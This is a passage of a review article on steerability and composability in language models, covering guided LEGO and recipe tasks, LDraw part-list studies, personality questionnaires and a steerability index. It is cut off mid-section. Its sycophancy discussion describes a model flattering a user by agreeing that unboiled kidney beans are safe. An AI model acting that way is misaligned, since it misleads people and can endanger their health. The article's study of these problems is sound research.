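# Steerability and Composability in Large Language Models: Definitions, Tests and Evidence

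## What steerability and composability mean for a language model

Steerability is how well people can direct a language model to a specified outcome. Composability is a model's ability to break things into parts and to assemble parts into a new whole. Researchers began to test the two together in 2023. Each word now covers several properties, so a good score on one test may be weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

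A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word in a document. A user gives it a prompt, and it answers by predicting what should follow. Many systems divide the prompt into the user's message and a system prompt, in which a developer sets the style and task for the whole conversation. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. After the first round of training, developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*, attributes most of the model's capabilities to the first round of training and its steering to the later rounds. Before those later rounds, the model needed careful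 prompting even to respond to a question with an answer.

A cooking task can illustrate the various definitions. A cook has kidney beans, rice, tomatoes, yoghurt and chillies, and asks a model for a mild dish made from them. The ingredients are the parts to assemble, and "mild" is the target.

### Where the two words come from

The term "steerability" predates today's chatbots. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) applied it to image generators in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, by analogy with the "steerable filters" that Freeman and Adelson described in 1991. These generators turn a list of numbers into a picture. The researchers looked for directions in the space of those numbers that would zoom in, shift the object or change its colour, and they measured steerability by how far they could move in each direction before the picture stopped changing or became unrealistic.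 They could turn red sports cars blue but could not recolour fire engines, and they suspected this was because nearly all the fire engines in the training photographs were red.

OpenAI used the word more loosely. Its GPT-4 announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted on 14 March 2023, listed steerability, factuality and staying within guardrails as areas of its "best-ever results (though far from perfect)". Under the heading "Steerability", OpenAI explained that developers could now prescribe the model's style and task in the system message, but it gave no metric. Noever and Hyams (2023) pointed out this gap in *AI Text-to-Behavior* and proposed a score based on a personality questionnaire.

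Later that year, Noever and Noever (2023), in *Visual AI and Linguistic Intelligence Through Steerability and Composability*, paired steerability with composability and tested both on fourteen guided tasks, using the version of GPT-4 that could read images. They briefly define steerability as "model follows instructions" and composability as "model rearranges according to instruction". More fully, a steerable model can be "guided or directed toward a specific outcome" or can follow a set of instructions, and a composable one can "combine disparate elements to create something new". Their analogy is a box of LEGO bricks, which a child can build up, take apart and build into something else. They counted a success for steerability when the model completed the task as defined over repeated exchanges, and for composability when it assembled or disassembled parts to complete a picture, a text challenge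 or a recipe.

These definitions overlap because the short one for composability includes "according to instruction". A model that ignores instructions therefore meets neither definition, and a model that gives the cook a decent bean stew meets both. The fuller definition of steerability also combines reaching an outcome with following instructions, which later researchers have treated separately.

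### Steerability and its neighbours

Benchmarks of instruction following usually record only whether a response satisfies a request. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the distance between what the user asked for and what the model produced. Suppose a cook wants a heat of 2 on a ten-point scale, and two models produce dishes at 3 and 9. A strict check fails both, but the distances of 1 and 7 show that the first model was close. The paper measures several attributes of a text at once, so a change that nobody requested also adds to the error. Instruction following can also come in degrees, which blurs the line between it and steerability. *DIAL* (2026), for example, describes a method that lets a user choose how strongly a model should adhere to an instruction such as "Keep it short".

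Researchers also disagree about whether changing a model's output is enough to count as steering it. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, define steerability under prompting as the degree to which prompts can move a model's behaviour away from its baseline. Work on pluralism, the aim of having models represent differing human perspectives, sets a stricter standard. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model steerably pluralistic if its response faithfully reflects the attribute it is given, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a change in the output does not establish such fidelity. If the cook asks for the beans as people in Punjab make them and the model just adds a spoonful of curry powder to its usual recipe, the output has changed but hardly reflects how people in Punjab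 cook beans.

Alignment concerns which behaviour is wanted. Miehling and colleagues note that much of the field treats "steering" and "aligning" as interchangeable, and they use "steerability" for the extent to which either can succeed. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers', and developers' above users'. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that developers and users can customize a model only within boundaries set by the platform's rules. A model that will not move past such a boundary is less steerable but, by its developer's standards, better aligned. More steerability is therefore not always an improvement, and Miehling and colleagues warn that people can more easily induce a highly steerable model to validate a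 harmful view.

Sycophancy is harder to separate from steerability. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes it as adapting output to please users even when the result is flawed or incorrect, and finds its boundary with personalization unclear. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that related work treats adaptation to context as steerability rather than sycophancy, for instance when a test deliberately steers a model toward a community's norms. Suppose the cook says, wrongly, that soaked kidney beans need no boiling. Undercooked kidney beans are poisonous, so a model that agrees has repeated a false belief, whereas a model that makes the dish mild has only met a preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its grading. Annotators label each user claim for validity, stakes and openness, so that a grader can tell appropriate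 agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

Steerability is a property of a model, and steering methods are the means of steering it. The main ones are prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares methods and reports that they work less well as the goal becomes more specific. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses a model's internal states during the first steps of writing to predict whether an intervention will take effect. In practice, nobody can observe steerability without using some method, and a model that does not respond to a prompt may respond to fine-tuning. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) include this dependence on the method in their definition, which treats a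 model as a set of outputs it can produce together with a mechanism through which people reach them.

### Three senses of composability

The sense of composability closest to Noever and Noever's is recombination within an output. The model receives parts, here the five ingredients, and combines them into a working whole. Anyone can inspect the recipe to see whether it calls for something the cook doesn't have, such as an onion.

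A second body of research studies whether a model can combine skills or rules it has learned. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, describe compositionality as the ability to extract concepts and rules from data and recombine them on problems unlike those in training. Compositional generalization is success on such unfamiliar combinations. For example, a model trained on text about bean stews and text about yoghurt sauces, but none that combines the two, would show it by working out when to add yoghurt to a stew so that it does not curdle.

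Composability also applies to controls on a single model. For example, an engineer who wants a short recipe in German might combine a setting that makes the model write in German with another that makes it brief. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, found that they could add two such controls together and keep both effects, but that adding three worked only partly. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports that controls combine effectively when the method accounts for their interactions and adjusts how each one acts according to context.

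A model can pass in one of these senses and fail in another because success in each has different causes. Beans, rice and tomatoes are a common combination, so a model may produce a good recipe from memory. A model that has mastered separate techniques may still lose track of the ingredient list and add onion. Two controls may work together simply because they act on nearly independent directions in the model's internal activity. Kang and colleagues observed this near-independence in their controls, but it is unrelated to whether the model can plan a meal.

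An experiment by Dimitriadis and Samothrakis supports this caution. They trained small neural networks on pictures of coloured shapes, each with an action to perform, such as moving the shape left or up. Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations, of which four were used for training and the other four for testing. Standard designs failed. One purpose-built network scored almost perfectly on one of the two tasks, but when the researchers inspected its final layer, they found no reusable parts. It succeeded because an assumption they had built into it happened to suit that task. The experiment shows that correct answers on new combinations do not prove compositional learning, but the networks were far smaller than language models, and we cannot infer how often the same thing happens in those.

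### The older principle of compositionality

Behind all three senses stands a principle from logic and linguistics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states it, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. For an expression with two parts:

M(f(a, b)) = F(M(a), M(b))

Here f is a rule of grammar that joins the parts a and b, M assigns a meaning to an expression, and F is the matching rule for joining meanings. If a is "Caesar" and b is "conquered Gaul", then M(a) is the man, M(b) can be the set of people who conquered Gaul, and F returns true if the man belongs to the set. Caesar belongs to it, so the sentence is true. If "Cicero" replaces "Caesar", the same F returns false.

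The formula can fail. Let M be heat on the ten-point scale and f the mixing of equal amounts. Chilli sauce scores 8, and tomatoes and yoghurt both score 0. If mixing only dilutes the heat, F is the average, and sauce with tomatoes scores 4. But yoghurt reduces chilli's heat by more than dilution alone would, so sauce with yoghurt might score 2. F would then have to return both 4 and 2 for the inputs 8 and 0, which no function can do. Heat is therefore not compositional under this description, although a fuller description of each ingredient might make it so.

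The principle does not specify what the parts are, so much depends on how one describes them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that one may treat a frozen phrase such as "a lot of" as a single unit. An experimenter can likewise count ingredients, techniques or whole sauces as the parts.

The principle of compositionality is about meanings in a language, whereas composability is an ability of a model. The link between them is the observation that people who understand some complex expressions can usually understand others that recombine the same parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this systematicity, and it is the human counterpart of compositional generalization. Opponents of the principle reply that the phenomenon is limited and that meaning sometimes depends on a speaker's intentions or the setting.

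The principle does not provide a measure either, as Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*. They propose one based on compression. It is the amount of extra information needed to describe the shortest good account of the whole, given the shortest good accounts of its parts. For example, two recipes might each spell out the same tomato sauce once. Moving the sauce to a separate page would not shorten either recipe alone, but it would shorten a book containing both, and that new page is compositional structure. Two unrelated recipes bound together add almost none. The ideal quantity cannot be computed, so Elmoznino and colleagues approximate it. The measure also describes the finished book and does not establish what its writer can do.

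### How a model can have one without the other

A model that had only memorized a thousand recipes, each correctly labeled for spiciness, could reliably supply a mild, medium or hot one on request, but it could not alter a recipe or devise one for an unfamiliar list of ingredients. It would be steerable for spiciness but not composable. In the extreme case, Vafa and colleagues observe, a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable in their sense, because the user always gets the best output it can produce.

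A model might turn any five ingredients into a coherent new dish but make every dish spicy, whatever the cook says. It would be composable, but not steerable with respect to how spicy the food is.

Steerability and composability are separate only when the target does not require assembling parts. Once the cook specifies "a mild dish from exactly these five things", the first model fails because it cannot assemble them. A steerability test whose target includes a new combination of parts is therefore partly a test of composability, and a low score is not enough to tell which ability was missing.

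### The kinds of evidence

Studies differ in who sets the target and who checks the result. Noever and Noever set their own tasks and judged success from the logs of their own dialogues, which can establish that a model did something once but not how reliably it would do so again. Miehling and colleagues ask a model whether it would say a given statement and count the answers. This procedure is repeatable, but they concede that a yes or no may only approximate how the model behaves in free text. Chang and colleagues use fixed formulas, such as a word count, which anyone can audit, but these cover only what a formula can capture. Vafa and colleagues take an output from a model, have one person try to reproduce it with the same model, and have other people rate the likeness. This ensures that the model can produce the target, but it gives people a goal that is not their own.

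| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | The question in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Guided case studies | Can a model finish a task while a person corrects it? | Do cook and model arrive at a mild bean dish together? |
| Questionnaire tests | How far do a model's answers move toward a requested personality or community? | Does it rate dishes as a chilli-hater would? |
| Rewriting tests | How close does a text land to a set target, and what else changes? | Is the milder recipe also twice as long? |
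| User studies | Can people reach an output that the model is able to produce? | Can a cook get the model to repeat a dish it once wrote? |
| Interventions inside the model | Do one or more internal controls have the intended effect? | Do the controls for German and for brevity work together? |
| Writing tests | Can a model meet several demands in one text? | Can it write the recipe as a sonnet that also explains boiling? |
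| Training experiments | Does a model learn parts that it can reuse in new combinations? | Can it join two techniques that it has only met apart? |
| Simulated assembly | Does the assembled object work, given a limited stock of parts? | Does the dish come out when someone cooks it from the list? |

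## Case studies: fourteen guided tasks and a brick-building sequel

Noever and Noever submitted their study on 18 November 2023, the same month OpenAI released the model they tested, a preview version of GPT-4 with vision. They took their tasks from maker spaces, shared workshops where people design and build things. In each task, a person guided the model from a starting point, such as a photograph or a problem, toward a finished design, recipe, chart or plan. A conference version came out in 2024 with the same tasks and scoring rules, but the dialogues appear only in the appendices of the 2023 version.

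### The fourteen tasks

In eight of the fourteen tasks, called "image to instruction," the model writes directions based on a picture. In the other six, called "stepwise," the user and the model work through a problem in text to produce either more text or an image.

| Predicted difficulty | Image to instruction | Stepwise text to text or image |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Bartender | Excel chart maker |
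| Medium | LEGO designer, aerospace designer, chef, origami, kintsugi, salad chef | Cyber defender, three-panel cartoonist |
| High | Satellite image analyst | Negotiator, genetic programmer, game self-player |

Kintsugi is the Japanese art of repairing broken objects. Genetic programming creates new solutions to a problem by mixing parts of earlier ones. In the game task, the model has to interact with a game and make decisions as it goes.

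The difficulty labels are estimates. Noever and Noever title the column "Predicted Completion Difficulty" and explain that they judged it subjectively, from the number of reasoning steps, the memory required and the complexity of the result. But their abstract lists the contrast between the easy bartender task and the hard game task among the "key findings" from 800 guided dialogues. These are the same labels as in the table, so they are not evidence that the model did better at cocktails than at games.

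The choice of tasks also limits what the results can show. Noever and Noever looked for a wide range of creative and technical skills, but they "filtered by outcomes that the LLM could deliver" as new texts or images. They may have meant only that the model cannot produce physical objects, such as a chair. If they also dropped tasks that the model did badly, the remaining fourteen would make it look more capable than it was.

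### Why the two scores overlap

Noever and Noever's scoring rules overlap, as their definitions do. To score for steerability, a model had to complete the task through "iterative responses", and to score for composability, it had to assemble or take apart the task's parts. Most of the tasks consist of assembling something, so whether the model finishes the assembly usually determines both scores.

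In the chef task, for example, the model receives a photograph of a fridge and has to plan a lunch. A lunch that uses only what is in the fridge passes on both steerability and composability, and one that needs other ingredients fails on both. The scores can differ if the model combines the ingredients well but ignores the request, such as by planning a dinner for six. The reverse is hard to imagine, since a model has to combine parts to complete an assembly task.

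Testing a model on several dialogues could separate steerability from composability better than a single dialogue can. An experimenter could keep the contents of the fridge fixed and ask for a light lunch, a spicy one and one that a child could make. If the dishes change to match, the model is steerable. The experimenter could then keep the request fixed and change the contents of the fridge, to see whether the model can work with unfamiliar combinations of ingredients. A model that can produce only one omelette recipe would do badly on both tests, although it might have passed the original one.

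Because the tasks allow "iterative responses", a pass or fail result also doesn't distinguish a model that plans a good lunch on the first try from one that needs nine corrections. The second model is harder to steer, and it succeeds partly because a person spotted its mistakes. Counting the corrections would show the difference.

### The LEGO dialogue

The LEGO dialogue, which Noever and Noever print in full, is the closest match to their analogy of a child with a box of bricks. It begins with a photograph of a kit, and the model writes instructions for building a chair. This mainly tests composability, since the bricks are the parts and the chair is the new whole. The test is weak unless someone compares the instructions with the kit. Almost any chair has legs, a seat and a back, so a model could write plausible instructions without using the photograph.

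The user then asks the model to build the chair without enough red bricks. This tests steerability, because the model has to accept a new condition, and composability, because it has to find a substitute that still makes a chair. Some substitutions are harder than others. Swapping a red brick for a blue one of the same size doesn't change the structure, but replacing one long brick with two short ones creates a seam, where the chair may break unless another brick bridges it.

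The missing armrests are mainly a steerability problem, because the model left out something the user wanted. Adding them afterward is also a small test of composability, since they have to attach to a chair whose design is already settled.

The chair also changes from one image to the next. Changes the user didn't ask for that accompany one they did are side effects, and they are a failure of steerability even if each picture shows a good chair. The cause may lie partly outside the language model. OpenAI's *About DALL·E 3* explains that ChatGPT turns a user's idea into a detailed text prompt for DALL·E 3, a separate image model. If the chair pictures were made this way, the image model received a description that fits many different chairs, so each picture would show a new chair and the user would have no way to keep the old one.

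Finally, the model's output includes the caveat that it does not have the kit's inventory. Without one, neither the model nor a reader of the dialogue can determine how many red bricks there are or whether the chair fits the kit. Counting the bricks in the photograph would not have solved the problem, because the model may give only approximate counts of objects in images, according to an OpenAI list of weaknesses that Noever and Noever reproduce. The dialogue shows the model proposing a chair and revising it on request, but it does not establish that anyone could build the chair from that kit.

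### What the appendices record

Noever and Noever planned to assess success from logs of the number of completed tasks, the user's corrections and the steps between design stages. The appendices contain the dialogues but no such tallies, and they include only about 100 prompts, although the paper states a total of 800.

It is also unclear what the 800 are, because the abstract calls them "guided dialogs" and the results section calls them "sequences" of instruction and collaborative assembly. If they were separate dialogues spread evenly over the fourteen tasks, each task would have had about 57 attempts, enough for a rough success rate, whereas turns within a conversation could mean a single long attempt per task. The printed dialogues fit the second reading better, but even then most of the turns would be unpublished.

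The dialogues are still useful as records of particular failures. In the genetic programming task, a seating plan repeats C, H and I and leaves out B, F and J. With three letters repeated and three missing, the plan can have the right number of places and look correct until someone checks every name. Combining parts of earlier solutions tends to cause this error. For example, ABCD and CDAB each seat four people once, but joining the first half of ABCD to the second half of CDAB gives ABAB, which seats two people twice and leaves two out. A working program needs an extra step to repair such plans. The seating plan is a clear failure of composability that anyone can verify without taste or expertise.

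Other dialogues show how much a person contributed. The salad task includes retries, and the satellite task includes manual help. Both are reasonable in a study of collaboration, but they make it harder to credit the model with the result. Success after a retry is also weaker evidence of reliability than success on the first try.

Noever and Noever report no baseline, no systematic repeats and no independent raters. A baseline for the fridge task could be the same request without the photograph, which would show whether the photograph improved the lunches. Repeats would show how often the model succeeds, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Independent raters matter because the people who wrote the prompts also decided when to stop and whether the outcome was good enough.

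In their conclusion, Noever and Noever mostly restate OpenAI's list of weaknesses, such as trouble with rotated text, fisheye images and the positions of chess pieces. They also propose a future experiment that would supply the comparison between people and models that the fourteen tasks lack. Both would receive the same unrelated elements and combine them into a story, artwork or product, and standardized creativity tests would score the results.

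Nobody can fill the gaps by rerunning the original dialogues on the same model. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Has GPT-4 Vision Preview been replaced or removed?*, quotes an error message saying that the model "has been deprecated". OpenAI is also retiring an older image model and recommends versions of GPT Image 2.6 instead. The study is best read as a record of what one early multimodal model did when two people used it.

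### From prose to parts lists

Noever (2025), in *Prompt-to-Parts*, returned to LEGO two years later and addressed the problem of the missing inventory. This time the model does not describe a chair in prose. It works through a Python library, a collection of ready-made functions, to produce a file in LDraw, a text format for LEGO models. *BrickNet* (2026) describes the format as a plain list of parts, each with a type, colour, position and rotation. A single red brick, two studs wide and four long, looks like this:

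`1 4 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 3001.dat`

The first number, 1, marks the line as a part, and the 4 is the code for red. The next three numbers give the position, here the origin. The following nine give the rotation, here none, and 3001.dat identifies the type of brick. One LDraw unit is about 0.4 millimetres, and a standard brick is 24 units high, or 9.6 millimetres.

Noever compares LDraw with the notation that records a whole chess position in one line of text. He expected such a compact language to help models design larger objects more reliably. An LDraw file specifies exactly where each part goes, but it can still describe something that nobody can build. Suppose we add a second brick directly above the first. The middle of the three position numbers gives the height, which becomes more negative as we go up. At −24, the second brick sits exactly on top. At −20, it sinks 1.6 millimetres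 into the brick below, and at −34 it hangs 4 millimetres above it. All three lines are valid LDraw. The format includes no physical validation, as Pun, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrickWright*.

The largest design is a model of the International Space Station. The prompt was "construct the large-scale detailed ISS model in LEGO", and the result has 3,122 parts of 17 types, in 112 steps. This is an easy test of steerability because the prompt sets no size, colour scheme or limit on parts, so many different models would satisfy it.

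The number of parts is also a weaker measure of composability than it seems. Noever attributes 1,816 of the parts, or 58 percent, to a final phase of details such as handrails and solar cells. Many of these follow a simple rule. For example, the station's main truss is 150 studs long and has bracing every three studs, which makes 51 positions counting both ends. Four parts at each position come to 204, exactly the number of cross-members he reports. A short loop of code could place them all. Doubling the truss's length would add hundreds of parts without requiring any new idea about how they fit together.

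A much smaller example is a better test than the 2023 dialogue, which offered no way to check parts against a fixed inventory. Noever started with 47 parts, weighing about 50 grams in total, and reports 20 tools that someone could build from them, including a hammer, a clamp, a ruler, tweezers and a funnel. The tools use 153 parts in total, an average of between seven and eight each, so a user has to take some apart to build others, as with the child's LEGO bricks. Anyone with the files could count the parts in each tool and check that it stays within the stock.

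Noever calls the 20 tools "verified" but describes no physical builds. He estimates that an astronaut who needed a screwdriver, a hammer, a ruler and a clamp in turn could assemble them in 14 minutes, while a 3D printer would take more than seven hours. That comparison assumes the brick tools would work, but he acknowledges that the screwdriver's blunt, rectangular tip does not properly engage a screw. The measuring tools are supposed to need no calibration because the bricks have known dimensions, but he gives the height of a brick as 24 millimetres when it is 9.6 millimetres, or 24 LDraw units. A depth gauge labelled according to the paper would be wrong by a factor of two and a half.

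### The D, M and I scores

Noever scores each design on three scales, each worth up to three points. D (design) covers valid parts, legal coordinates and correct syntax. M (the model as an object) covers whether the parts connect and whether the assembly is stable and can do its job. I (instructions) covers whether they are complete, unambiguous and possible to carry out.

| Design | Parts | Steps | D | M | I | Reported total |
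|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval castle | 860 | 82 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Space station | 3,122 | 112 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Twenty tools | 153 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| MH-60 helicopter | 746 | 95 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The station and the helicopter have identical marks, but the station's total is given as 9 when it should be 8. The 9 is probably a slip, since the reported average of 8.5 is correct only if the total is 8. The helicopter has 746 parts in this table and 928 in the text. These errors are small, but they matter because the paper's evidence consists largely of such counts.

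The more serious problem is that Noever does not say who assigned the marks or how. The D scores are the easiest to trust, because a program can check syntax. The M scores are harder to accept, because the tools received full marks on a scale that includes doing the job, although the paper concedes that the screwdriver has the wrong tip. The I scores raise a similar doubt. Noever says a normal page of LEGO instructions adds five to ten parts, but the station averages 28 per step and still scored three out of three. The 20 tools average one step each, so there was hardly any sequence to get wrong.

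Noever also proposes tasks that would test steerability and composability together, such as making a tool longer, adding a second grip, or using fewer parts without losing the function. These tasks would be more informative than the original prompts because each one specifies what should change and what should stay the same. He reports no scores for them.

He acknowledges that the system can produce parts that float unattached or overlap, because it is designed to produce valid LDraw rather than a buildable object. It also cannot test whether a design would hold together under load. These admissions conflict with a claim in the paper's appendix that every part placement in the station is "physically realizable". Floating and overlapping parts are also the two failures in the example of the second brick, and a valid file can contain either.

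### How much of the composing the library does

The software library handles much of the task. According to Noever, it enforces the syntax, lists the available parts, converts coordinates and breaks complex shapes into manageable subassemblies. Breaking shapes down in this way is half of composability. He describes the design as a deliberate trade, in which explicit rules in the tools replace knowledge inside the model. The practical advantage is that an engineer can inspect and correct a rule in a program much more easily than a language model's learned behavior.

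The brick-building study does not show what the model contributed. The space station follows NASA's assembly sequence, uses round bricks for the pressurized modules and has yellow handrails every four studs. Noever observes that such details would be hard to infer from the prompt alone. They could have come from the model's training or from human-written code in the library. Finding out would require giving the same model the same prompts with and without the library, which Noever did not do.

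In 2026, Pun and colleagues tested four models on 512 descriptions of LEGO builds, with and without their toolkit. The toolkit has functions for joining bricks by their connectors and a validator that reports collisions and floating parts. They counted a build as valid if it used only real parts, with none colliding or floating. Without the toolkit, the models could still write and run their own programs and consult the LDraw documentation. For three of the models, the researchers also removed the validator and the joining functions in turn.

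| Model | No toolkit | Toolkit without validator | Toolkit without joining functions | Full toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 9% | 53% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% | 59% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | not tested | not tested | 100% |

The toolkit helped the weakest model most, but even GPT-6 Astra produced an invalid build almost a third of the time without it. The strongest models could already do much of the task, and the tools removed their remaining errors. The joining functions alone raised Luna's score from 9 to 53 percent, which suggests that many of its failures came from the difficulty of calculating coordinates, since a model may know that a wheel goes on an axle and still put it in the wrong place.

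Without the joining functions, Luna still scored 99.6 percent on validity, but its average build shrank from 27 parts to 7, and its match to the description fell by about half on one automatic measure. Pun and colleagues found that it often built simple structures, such as a stack of four bricks, which are easy to make valid but do not satisfy a request for a helicopter. A test that checked only for collisions and floating parts would have missed this large loss of steerability.

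The results make it likely that Noever's library accounts for a substantial part of what his model achieved, though they do not apply to it directly because it lacked this kind of physical check. Noever also tried to score whether a build is stable and whether a person could assemble it in the given order, both of which Pun and colleagues leave out.

### From one success to a success rate

One castle of 860 parts shows that a model can build such a castle, but not how reliably it could build another. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, a single success is compatible with almost any value of p, even one as low as 5 percent. Ten successes in a row have a probability of p¹⁰, which is below 5 percent when p is less than about 74 percent. The full-toolkit tests by Pun and colleagues had 512 successes out of 512, and the same calculation puts p above 99.4 percent for prompts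 of that kind.

This reasoning assumes that we see every attempt. Noever calls his designs "notable outputs" and does not say how many attempts it took to produce them. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so a handful of good examples can come from an unreliable system.

Failures are often more informative than successes because they suggest what to fix. The seating plan needs a check for duplicates, the changing chair needs an image model that can edit an existing picture, and the blunt screwdriver needs a tapered part that was missing from the library. A pass rate alone would not have revealed these fixes. But one failure cannot show how common a problem is, or whether another model would share it.

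For the same reason, we cannot measure progress by comparing the 2023 chair with the 2025 space station. The later system used a newer model, but it also had a different format, a library of functions and a different task, and any of these could explain the improvement.

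## Questionnaire tests: taking on a personality or a community's views

In a guided dialogue such as the one about the LEGO chair, a person judges whether the model followed directions. A questionnaire requires little of that judgment. The tester gives the model a persona (a set of traits or opinions to adopt), asks it a fixed list of questions and counts the answers. But a model may answer in character without behaving in character, so it is less clear what the count measures.

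### A personality test taken in character

Noever and Hyams gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five, a widely used set of personality traits. Each of their five prompts told the model to act out an extreme version of one trait and to rate statements such as "Am the life of the party" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). In this table, each row is a prompt and each column is a score on the questionnaire.

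| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extroversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 37 | 25 | 38 | 38 | 25 |
| Conscientiousness | 33 | 39 | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| Extroversion | 33 | 25 | 37 | 37 | 24 |
| Agreeableness | 30 | 33 | 34 | 38 | 18 |
| Neuroticism | 25 | 22 | 11 | 21 | 45 |

The paper gives the scale as 0 to 50, but the printed answers produce these totals only if neuroticism runs from 10 to 50 and the other traits from 0 to 40. The neuroticism score of 45 is therefore equivalent to 35 on the other scales. It is still well above the neuroticism scores under the other prompts, none of which exceeds 25 (equivalent to 15).

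The prompts did not separate the sociable traits from one another. The openness prompt raised extroversion and agreeableness to 38, one point higher than openness itself, and the extroversion prompt produced equal scores for extroversion and agreeableness. The two prompts produced almost the same personality, with scores that differed by four points on openness and by at most one on every other trait. Noever and Hyams attribute the overlap to the way these positive traits go together.

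The totals also obscure contradictory answers. Under the neuroticism prompt, the model gave "Have frequent mood swings" a 4 and "Change my mood a lot" a 1. The table doesn't include the model's scores without a persona, so we cannot tell how much any prompt changed them. If the model scored 36 for agreeableness by default, a score of 38 would show little effect from the prompt.

### An index of how far prompts move the answers

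Miehling and colleagues included the missing baseline and varied the amount of steering. They used a public Anthropic collection of statements, each labelled as pointing toward or away from one trait or belief. For example, "I value harmony and sympathetic attitudes" points toward agreeableness, and "I am cold and aloof" points away from it. They kept 32 dimensions, including personality traits, political views and ethical theories. Each had 300 reliably labelled statements in each direction, 100 for steering and 200 for testing.

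The model first reads each test statement without steering and answers yes or no to whether it would say something like it. A yes to a statement that points toward the trait counts as positive, and so does a no to one that points away. The scores across all dimensions form the model's evaluation profile. The researchers then add k steering statements to the system prompt, under the words "You abide by the following principles", and ask again. They repeat this with different values of k, steering both toward and away from the trait.

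Answers with more certain labels count for more. If a label has confidence c, its answer gets a weight of 2(c − 0.5), which is 0.9 when c is 0.95 and zero when c is 0.5, where the label is no better than chance. The weighted answers produce a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible share of positive answers is for the model.

The steerability index compares these curves by their Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. For steering in the positive direction:

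index = [W(baseline, all positive) − W(steered, all positive)] / W(all positive, all negative)

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and the goal of steering is to make every answer positive. If 60 percent of the answers are positive before steering, 40 percent would have to switch, so the distance from the goal is 0.4. If 80 percent are positive after steering, the distance is 0.2. The distance between all-negative and all-positive answers is 1, so the index is (0.4 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.2. Perfect steering would have reduced the second distance to zero, giving an index of 0.4. The index is negative if the model moves away from the goal.

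### What the ceiling does to comparisons

The baseline therefore limits the index. A model that starts with a share b of positive answers can reach at most 1 − b in the positive direction and b in the negative one. This makes models hard to compare. Without steering, Phi-3-medium gives extraverted answers 50.5 percent of the time and Phi-3-mini 92.3 percent. If a prompt made both models answer every question as an extravert, Phi-3-medium would have an index of about 0.50 and Phi-3-mini about 0.08, even though their answers would be the same.

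Dividing the movement by the room available instead, so that moving 0.2 out of a possible 0.4 scores one half, fails near the ceiling. Llama-3-8B starts at 99 percent on political liberalism, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the uncertainty is larger than the room left. Reporting the baseline and the steered share next to the index would show how far a model moved and where it ended up.

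Miehling and colleagues tested six models: Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Granite-7B and Granite-13B from IBM, and Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium from Microsoft. Many baselines were skewed. Llama-3-8B, for example, started above 90 percent on 13 of the 32 dimensions. Models also tended to be easier to steer in one direction, usually the negative one, and some did not move in the positive direction at all on certain dimensions. The conference version, published in April 2025, again concludes that many current models have limited steerability.

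The ceiling accounts for some of this asymmetry. The paper's main example is belief in utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. All six models started between 74 and 94 percent positive on it, so even a perfectly steerable model would have scored at most 0.26 upward and at least 0.74 downward.

Adding steering statements moved the models further, but the curves flattened as k grew. The more advanced models reached higher values and levelled off sooner, which Miehling and colleagues attribute to better internal representations that let a model infer the request from fewer examples. The ceiling would also flatten the curves, since a model at 95 percent has only five points left to gain.

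Each statement belongs to a single dimension, so the benchmark also cannot show whether steering one trait changes another. It would not detect the overlap between extroversion and agreeableness in Noever and Hyams's table.

### Matching the views of Reddit communities

A model's owner may want it to speak for a particular group rather than display a single trait. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests this with communities on Reddit, a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits. It uses 30 contrasting pairs of subreddits in 19 domains, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree, or r/linux and r/windows.

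For each topic that both subreddits in a pair discussed, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 50 comments from each subreddit with the subreddits' names removed. GPT-4o wrote questions and answered them as each community would. This produced about 5,500 multiple-choice items, counting each community's version of a question separately, and more than 10,000 open-ended examples. The researchers call GPT-4o's answers "silver labels" because they stand in for answers from the communities themselves.

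They then asked 13 models to choose among four options under five kinds of prompt. For seven of these models, the table gives the percentage of answers that matched the silver labels. The "off-topic" and "on-topic" prompts included 12 of the open-ended examples.

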